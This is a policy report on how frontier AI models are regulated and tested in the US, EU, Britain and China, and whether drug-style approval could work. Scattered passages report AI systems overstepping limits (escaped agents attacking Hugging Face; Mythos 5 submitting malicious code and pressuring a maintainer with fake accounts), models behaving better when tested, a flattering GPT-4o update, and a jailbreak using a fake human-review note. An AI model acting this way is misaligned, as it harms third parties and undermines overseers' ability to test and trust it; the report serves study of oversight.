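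Some incidents led to little new regulation. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, during a road test. Investigators found that the car's software had not been designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the safety driver had been watching a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's tests within about a week. In 2021 federal regulators began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but Congress did not pass a law requiring approval of the driving software. The death in 2023 of a Belgian man who had confided in a chatbot for weeks prompted calls for regulation, but no law was passed in response.

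Rules can also come before harm. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and in September 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, although no such catastrophe had occurred. Many of the early warnings about AI came from scientists in the field, as they did with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Unlike the DNA researchers, AI developers already had products on sale and investors to satisfy, which may be one reason California's law relies mainly on disclosure.

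The Hugging Face attack is therefore hard to use as a test of the theory that accountability follows harm. California already had a law on frontier models when the attack happened, but the state's lawsuit rests on general laws about unfair business and public nuisance that are much older than AI. It is also too early to say what else the attack will lead to. Congress took nearly nine months to act on the Elixir deaths, even with a bill already before it, and fewer than five months have passed since the agents got out.

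## What testing and disclosure must AI developers do before release?

No law in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires a developer to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 require developers to publish or report information. But in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a release. The government relied partly on export law, which Congress did not write for AI safety tests.

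### The Mythos model and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, and gave it only to a small group of partners. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the Trump administration had until then spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to override state safety laws, but Mythos led it to change its approach.

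In May Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, made his comparison with "an FDA drug". Taken literally, it would have put the burden of proof on developers, but the order that followed was much weaker. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. Officials had originally proposed a 90-day review period, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, but the signed version allows 30 days.

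The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up the following process:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities.
- A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
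- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers face no penalty under the order for staying out, and those that take part do not have to run their own tests or publish anything. The threshold depends only on a model's cybersecurity capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself bring a model under the order.

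On paper, the order creates voluntary pre-market notification. Fenwick points out that the public could still wait longer than 30 days, because release to trusted partners usually comes first.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, and the controls as a ban on its use by foreigners. But Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, probably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality. It restored them on 1 July.

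On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

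Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, while the FDA took a median of nearly a year to decide on new drugs in 2024. But a drug company knows the FDA's target date when it applies, whereas neither AI company could look up how long it would wait or what it had to show to end the wait.

CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that administration officials then began deciding which companies could use new models first, a choice developers had previously made themselves. In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it.

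### The dispute over unofficial licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner writes that because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, or whether a participating developer can still share its models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the longer essay for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, so the two pieces are not independent support for the claim. There, Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "request" has good reason to think that refusing will hurt it.

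The White House disagrees, and one of its officials told CNBC that it does not approve releases by private companies. That is correct under the June order, but the government's leverage does not come from that order. Days before the Commerce Department acted, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability in court. Export law suits that approach because Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary procedures for challenging a federal agency.

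Critics on both left and right object to the lack of a clear approval standard. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," PYMNTS reports. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has complained that nobody knows what the standard is.

"Licensing" seems a fair word for the companies' position that summer, but the arrangement differs greatly from drug approval, which ties the veto to a compulsory test. The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, at least temporarily, but it has not required any test that a developer could prepare for, and the benchmark it uses is classified. The FDA must also give its reasons and offer a hearing when it rejects a drug, whereas the June order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

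The lack of a standard makes abuse harder to detect. The Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them too. But without a published test, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials acted because of a danger or out of hostility toward Anthropic.

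Export controls are also poorly suited to safety. They are meant to keep technology away from foreigners, but a model may be just as dangerous in American hands. They have generally not applied to publicly available information, so it is less clear what the government could do about a model that its developer had already released for free download.

### Outside auditors by 31 December

On 29 September, Trump signed a safety accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord had no dates at first, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that each company would form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will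 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies also have January dates for control standards and board reviews.

The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and Faisal notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty. The accord therefore falls outside the five regimes, which are all legal duties. It could still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly promises an audit but doesn't conduct one might face a claim that it misled its customers.

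AI developers will also hire their own auditors, as European medical device makers hired the bodies that certified their products. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient, and leniency is easier when there is no agreed standard for "safety".

Some of what the administration asks for is no longer voluntary. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), AI companies have had to report security incidents to federal agencies and fix them since 9 October, but the administration had not said what would happen to companies that didn't comply.

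### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed more detailed rules on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois modeled SB 315 on these two laws and enacted it in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

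California's law applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes human control. This definition excludes harm spread across separate incidents, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide in conversations with individual teenagers.

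A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report when it releases a new model, which summarises its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

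California's SB 53 does not specify which tests a developer must run or which results should stop a release. The developer decides both in its own framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This places SB 53 between the Toxics Release Inventory, which set no limits, and the drinking-water reports, which measured suppliers against federal limits. Because developers write the standard they are held to, one that commits to little has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

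Developers can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. The EPA rarely challenged similar secrecy claims in chemical notices, which is a reason to watch how much AI developers remove. The emergency office keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027.

Legislators in California and New York considered a stricter rule. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed it and replaced much of the bill's text with wording from the law California had since enacted.

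California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds that developers must report involve an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct fit the fourth kind. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026 would have counted some incidents that caused no harm.

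New York's version is somewhat stricter as written. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost $3 million. The law also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive their filings. But it does nothing for employees who report problems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors. If anyone had used such a channel at OpenAI, the summaries might have alerted its leaders to the warning signs that preceded the attack on Hugging Face.

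Illinois is also the only one of the three to require an independent audit of large developers. MultiState reports that supporters tried and failed to get this requirement into the two earlier laws. An audit gives outsiders more reason to believe what a developer publishes, but it doesn't let anyone stop a release.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, defends the states' approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument has some merit, since a list of required tests written in 2023 would probably have missed the abilities that made Mythos alarming. But lawmakers could require developers to meet a standard without specifying the tests in the statute, much as Congress left the details of drug trials to the FDA in 1962.

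The three laws may in practice apply nationwide, since a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. KPMG warns that the federal government may still challenge some state laws under an earlier Trump order. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that how California carries out its law will matter well beyond the state.

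### The European Union's AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

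The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike California's law, the Act requires developers to test, but leaves most of the details to them and to a voluntary code of practice.

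Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model, though some delay is allowed. They also agree to generally involve independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with California's $1 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act gives models that were already on the market in August 2025 until August 2027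 to comply, a temporary exemption similar to the one REACH gave existing chemicals.

The Act's more important similarity to REACH is that the developer must produce the evidence but can release the model before any official has judged it. Under REACH, regulators later found that many companies had filed incomplete data and kept selling. The Commission could avoid this more easily with AI, because it has to follow perhaps a few dozen models instead of tens of thousands of registrations. The Act's main gap is that its duties mostly concern models that a company places on the market, so it would probably not have covered an unreleased model like the one chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

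*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says a consensus is emerging among governments that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This consensus covers disclosure but leaves open what should happen when a model does badly.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law specific to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, has tested many of them before release, sometimes jointly with its American counterpart. Developers give it access voluntarily. The institute can report its findings to the developer and the government, and it publishes some results, but it cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. General laws on consumer protection and online safety apply once a product is in use.

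China is closer to pre-market approval. A company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public generally has to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator first. Under the technical standard, testers put at least 1,000 sample questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. But the test mostly covers content, including political content, and the rules do not apply to models that a company uses only internally. A government can therefore make release depend on a test score, but China's example does not show that such a test prevents the harms that worry American legislators.

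### Three bills that would let the government block a release

Congress has begun to consider real vetoes. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published an early draft bill in June 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal plan on frontier safety so far, but that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. The two representatives introduced part of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

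Two stronger proposals have followed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

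Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three for the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who does the testing and what happens if the government does nothing:

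| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Government evaluators working inside the company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| What a developer needs for release | A model that meets federal safety standards | The government's approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet |
| How the government can stop it | The Commerce Secretary can block it | By withholding approval | By blocking a dangerous model |
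| Nearest regime | Between notification and approval | Pre-market approval | Pre-market notification |

The difference between SAFE and MONITOR resembles the one between the 1938 drug law, which let a drug go on sale if officials did not object, and the 1962 law, which required their approval. According to Hashim and colleagues, only MONITOR requires approval before every release. They still consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would require tests before a company used a model internally as well as before release. That requirement would have covered OpenAI's unreleased model. SAFE would also make developers liable for some of the unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

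SAFE would go beyond drug and chemical law by letting the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a given level of human oversight. The FDA, by comparison, decides whether a company may sell a drug but does not control how quickly it discovers new ones. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI's powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

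The worry about the auditors in September's accord also applies to the independent organisations in the other two bills. FRONTIER partly addresses it. In the July version, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), a new under secretary for AI security would license and oversee the organisations and have 180 days to write the rules for doing so. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, making it harder for a company to satisfy the law by promising very little.

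Timing is SAFE's biggest weakness, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, they would start in the second half of 2028, when most of the models on sale at the time of passage would be obsolete. The bill also may not pass. It has one Republican sponsor, the other two bills have none, and all three will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January unless they pass before then.

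Developers are lobbying over what a federal law should contain. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and wrote that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Large food and chemical companies also supported federal laws that suited them, so a company's support for regulation is little evidence of how strict the rules will be.

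### The rules in force

The table leaves out the three bills and includes New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers too small to be covered by these rules are mostly subject only to liability.

| Rule | Testing required | Who sees the results | Who can block a release | Penalty | Nearest regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | Nobody | Up to $1 million per violation | Disclosure |
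| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The public, in summary; a state office | Nobody | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus an independent audit | The public, in summary; the auditor | Nobody | Fines, much as in the other two states | Disclosure with an audit |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluation, including adversarial tests | The European Commission | Nobody in advance; the Commission can order a withdrawal | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Disclosure to a regulator, with powers after release |
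| US order of June 2026 | None; the government may test hacking ability if the developer agrees | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order | None | Voluntary notification |
| US export controls | None | Nobody | The Commerce Department, by barring foreign users | Fines or prison under export law | A veto without a test |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Monitoring by an outside auditor | The company and its auditor | Nobody | None | None; a voluntary promise |
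| US incident-reporting rule of October 2026 | None | Federal agencies receive incident reports | Nobody | Unclear | Disclosure to the government |
| Britain | None; voluntary tests by a government institute | The institute and the developer | Nobody | None | Liability alone |
| China's rules for public AI services | A security assessment, mainly of content | The internet regulator | The regulator | Suspension of the service | Pre-market approval |

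## Can an AI model be tested and approved like a drug or a chemical?

Three proposals in Congress would let officials block an AI model based on test results. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval can work this way only because the regulator can identify the product and the company, tests can measure the likely harms, the regulator can see the testing, and companies find it hard to evade the rules. They think frontier AI does not yet meet these conditions well, but that could change. Drug approval took most of a century to develop.

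### Models that change after approval

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients. A company that alters the molecule has a new drug and needs new trials.

An AI model is harder to define as a fixed product than a drug or chemical. Its developer may retrain it several times a year. A customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or connect it to tools that let it browse the web and run programs. Carpenter and Ezell note that any of these changes can alter the risk, so the original test results may no longer apply. It is also unclear whether a model built in nearly the same way as an approved one should count as new.

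Reviewing every model update would overwhelm a regulator. If ten developers each updated a model every two weeks, the regulator would face 260 reviews a year, about five times the number of new drugs the FDA approved in 2024.

The FDA already has a partial answer for medical software, called a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and explains how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) suggests that such plans could help with generative AI. They suit changes that the maker can describe in advance, such as retraining a program on newer scans. They would be less useful for an update that improves all of a model's abilities, including hacking, or for changes that customers make.

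A regulator must also decide which models need approval at all. Most proposals base this on the amount of computation used in training, because developers know it in advance and it roughly tracks ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that this measure could miss risky systems. The measure can also catch harmless ones. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, lists this problem among its main obstacles.

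### Who would apply for approval

A company that wants to sell a drug has to identify itself to the FDA, and has usually already identified itself to claim a patent. The developers of frontier models are also easy to find for now, because training is expensive. *Certified Safe* puts the largest investment in training one model at $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024, and projects $1 billion by 2027.

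Cheaper ways to develop models could bring in many smaller developers, which would find heavy reporting duties harder to meet. Companies also often deploy models they did not train. For example, a firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model chooses the safeguards and the customers, but may not know enough about the model to test it properly.

In its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA raises the possibility that a model's developer could file information about the model with the agency. Device makers could then refer to that file in their own applications, much as they already do with files from suppliers of materials. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This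 arrangement would help small companies that cannot inspect the model themselves, provided the developer agreed to file.

### Harms nobody has listed

Drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so scientists have standard ways to measure liver damage and extensive data on how often drugs cause it.

Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. Sometimes people can name a harm but cannot give it a probability. A terrorist might use a model to help make a virus, but there is no long record of such attacks from which to calculate the odds. In other cases, nobody has imagined the harm. They think the greatest obstacle to approving AI models may be that the risks are less well defined than in drug trials.

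The usual test for dangerous behaviour is red-teaming, also called adversarial testing. It works best for dangers somebody already suspects. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

Drug regulators have also had to work with an incomplete list of harms, but Frances Kelsey could demand proof that thalidomide would not harm a foetus, although no rule required it. A veto is therefore useful even when the list is incomplete, because a reviewer can add to it. But the same discretion would let an official delay a useful AI model over a remote fear. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

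A pill works the same way in a trial as at home, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, based on AISI's pre-release tests.

### No single measure of benefit

Regulators approve a drug for a particular use, but a general-purpose model may help one person learn algebra and another write a fraudulent email, so there is no single benefit to weigh against its risks.

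The AI Now Institute wants developers to prove the benefits they promise. It thinks drug-style review would work best for particular applications. For the underlying models, it suggests learning from how financial regulators handle risks that could spread through a whole system.

Approving one use at a time would make testing much easier, but people do not keep to approved uses. If a chatbot were approved only for tutoring, users would probably soon ask it about medicines. The developer could program it to refuse those questions, but the regulator would then have to test the refusals as well as the tutoring.

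A regulator could instead ask only whether certain risks are too high, such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, without weighing benefits. The EPA similarly ignores costs when it judges a new chemical. This approach needs a fixed limit. If a regulator approved any model that was no more than 5 percent riskier than the last one it had approved, the permitted risk could be about 80 percent higher after 12 approvals. Clearing medical devices because they are similar to earlier ones has the same weakness.

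### Tests the regulator can see

A drug trial is hard to hide because the company must file its plan with the FDA, and hospitals, review boards and outside statisticians take part. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers in an afternoon without telling anyone.

A developer that tests its own model can easily publish only the good results. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the developer runs all five and reports only the best result, it will have at least one pass to report 67 percent of the time.

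The law could require developers to register each test before running it, as drug companies must do for many trials. Government evaluators could also work inside the company, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes. Banking offers a precedent for such close supervision. According to Carpenter and Ezell, US regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI developers, by contrast, often hesitate to share information about their models and may not record all their internal tests.

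AI testers have far fewer resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and soaring computing costs are making it harder for researchers to evaluate frontier models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study based partly on interviews with 20 experts, recommends funding an AI regulator at least as well as those for aviation or nuclear power. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, for example, had revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff. The study suggests that large developers could pay part of the cost. But the AI Now Institute warns that the fees drug companies pay the FDA have given them some influence over the agency, because it must regularly account to them for its budget.

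### Internal use and open weights

Few patients get an unapproved drug through ordinary medical care, partly because doctors may refuse to prescribe it and insurers may refuse to pay. No comparable profession stands between an AI product and its users.

Approval at the point of sale comes too late for an AI model. Unlike a drug, which usually harms no one before it reaches the market, an unreleased model can do harm if someone steals it or if the developer uses it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

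Drug law already has an earlier check, since a company must apply to the FDA before it first gives a drug to people. An AI regulator could similarly require permission before a developer connects a new model to the internet or uses it for the company's own research. *Certified Safe* proposes starting checks even earlier, before training, but still treats unapproved use inside the company as a major challenge. Outsiders may be able to detect a large training run because it needs so much computing power, but they are much less likely to notice what employees do with the finished model.

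Open-weight models raise a different problem because people can keep their own copies. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, for free download. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require hosting sites to remove harmful models, which would make new copies harder to get but would not delete the copies people already have.

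A national regulator has little control over developers abroad, and strict rules could drive some developers to other countries. Carpenter and Ezell point out that with drugs, Europe instead moved towards the stricter American standards. But drug companies needed official permission to sell in each large market, while a developer that gives away its model's weights can reach users in most countries without it.

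### What pre-deployment testing has found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over about two years. Its testers looked for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways to get round a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. The testers still found a way past every system's safeguards. Outside testing probably contributed to the improvement, but companies also had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

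Developers have described a few of the faults that government testers found. In 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American testers had defeated early versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. One trick was to add a false note saying that a human had already reviewed the conversation. Anthropic fixed the fault. The same year, US testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, when combined, let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Both accounts came from the companies, so they are weak evidence of how many of the testers' findings went unfixed.

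A test that finds no problem is harder to interpret than one that does. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model for sabotage and found no confirmed case. The model may have been safe in this respect, or the tests may have left out the situations in which it would fail.

In April 2025, OpenAI's testing missed a fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and praised bad ideas, including, according to one user, a decision to stop taking medication. It had done well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company started to withdraw the update three days later.

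A regulator that relied on the same scores would probably have approved the update, but one that could act on the experts' doubts might have asked for another test. OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing the update quickly, which it could do only because the model ran on its own servers.

Testing can also do harm. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack, with internet access and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

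The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access and added live monitoring. It was ready to resume most of its work by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Designs for an approval system

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He had heard the idea at a closed briefing for US senators, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that Hinton put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars and wanted AI companies to face at least this kind of requirement.

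Hinton's proposal would put the burden of proof on developers, but it leaves open which tests they would have to pass. Other designs go into more detail:

| Proposal | What officials would review | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Models above a large computing threshold | Before and during training, and before release |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | General-purpose models, plus some high-risk applications built on them | Before sale, with audits and monitoring throughout |
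| AI Now Institute | Mainly applications, with compulsory records on the underlying model | Before sale, where review is strongest |
| FDA discussion paper | Finished medical devices that use generative AI | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards |

*Certified Safe* sets out the fullest procedure:

1. Before training, the developer describes the model, its timetable and the abilities it expects. The regulator checks the safety and security measures and authorises training.
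2. During training, which the regulator monitors, it writes a list of requirements for release. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer and the regulator use these experiments to check the model against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" that sets conditions for its use and requires continued safeguards.

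This procedure would let the regulator see a model long before release. It would also give the regulator a reason to ask for new tests if the model's abilities grew faster than the developer had predicted. But the regulator would write the requirements after the developer had begun spending heavily on training, so the developer would have a strong reason to push for easy ones. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that it will be hard to write a complete list of requirements and find reliable experiments for each.

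The plan is based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Air travel in the United States is very safe, but the FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the assessment to Boeing. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could easily become just as dependent on developers, because they employ many of the people who understand the models. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists the same kind of dependence among the limits of the FDA's approach, along with costs that could favour large companies.

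The FDA's discussion paper covers a narrower problem and does not set policy. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way, so the agency has time to write rules before such devices are common. The paper would sort devices by how serious a wrong answer could be and how independently the device acts. A program that only supplies information would need less scrutiny than one that changes a patient's treatment without a doctor.

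PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a test of competence, loosely based on how doctors qualify, because testing every possible conversation may be impractical. The maker would first test the device's knowledge and safety on standard questions, then check how the device performed with real patients' data or in realistic consultations. In one version, called shadow deployment, the device would run alongside normal care without affecting it.

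The comparison with doctors has limits, because examiners can assume that someone who answers hard questions about heart disease will also manage the easy ones, but an AI system may fail an easy question because of its wording. Lenz raises the more basic problem that the paper does not explain how makers should decide what performance is acceptable when a device can give different answers to the same question.

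The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if products are monitored more closely afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency's device centre has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it. That reluctance seems justified, since drug companies have often been slow to finish the studies they promised at approval. Monitoring a chatbot should be easier, because its maker can check samples of its answers every day, but somebody would still need the power to act on the results.

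### Where chemical law fits better

REACH, Europe's chemical law, avoids some of the problems of approving a general-purpose product. It requires a company to supply more data as a chemical's tonnage grows, but not to prove that the chemical is useful.

Training computation already plays a similar role in several AI laws, but it measures a model's likely ability, not how many people will use it. For ordinary failures, such as bad medical advice, the number of users matters more. If a model fails seriously once in every 10 million conversations, a service with a million conversations a day will average one serious failure every ten days, while a service with a billion will average 100 a day. A rule could therefore require more testing and monitoring as use grows, which would also spare small companies the full cost at the start.

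The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, because a single user could do enormous damage with a model that helped make a biological weapon. A law that covered both this risk and those that grow with use could require tests before release, based on what the model can do, and add duties as the number of users rose.

Grouping related chemicals also has a parallel in AI, because many products run on the same underlying model and may share its faults. In 2023 researchers found that strings of text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models often worked on commercial ones too. A serious fault in one model could therefore trigger new tests for every product built on it, and perhaps for similar models from other developers. It would be harder to infer that a model is safe from the safety of related models, since a little extra training can remove a safeguard.

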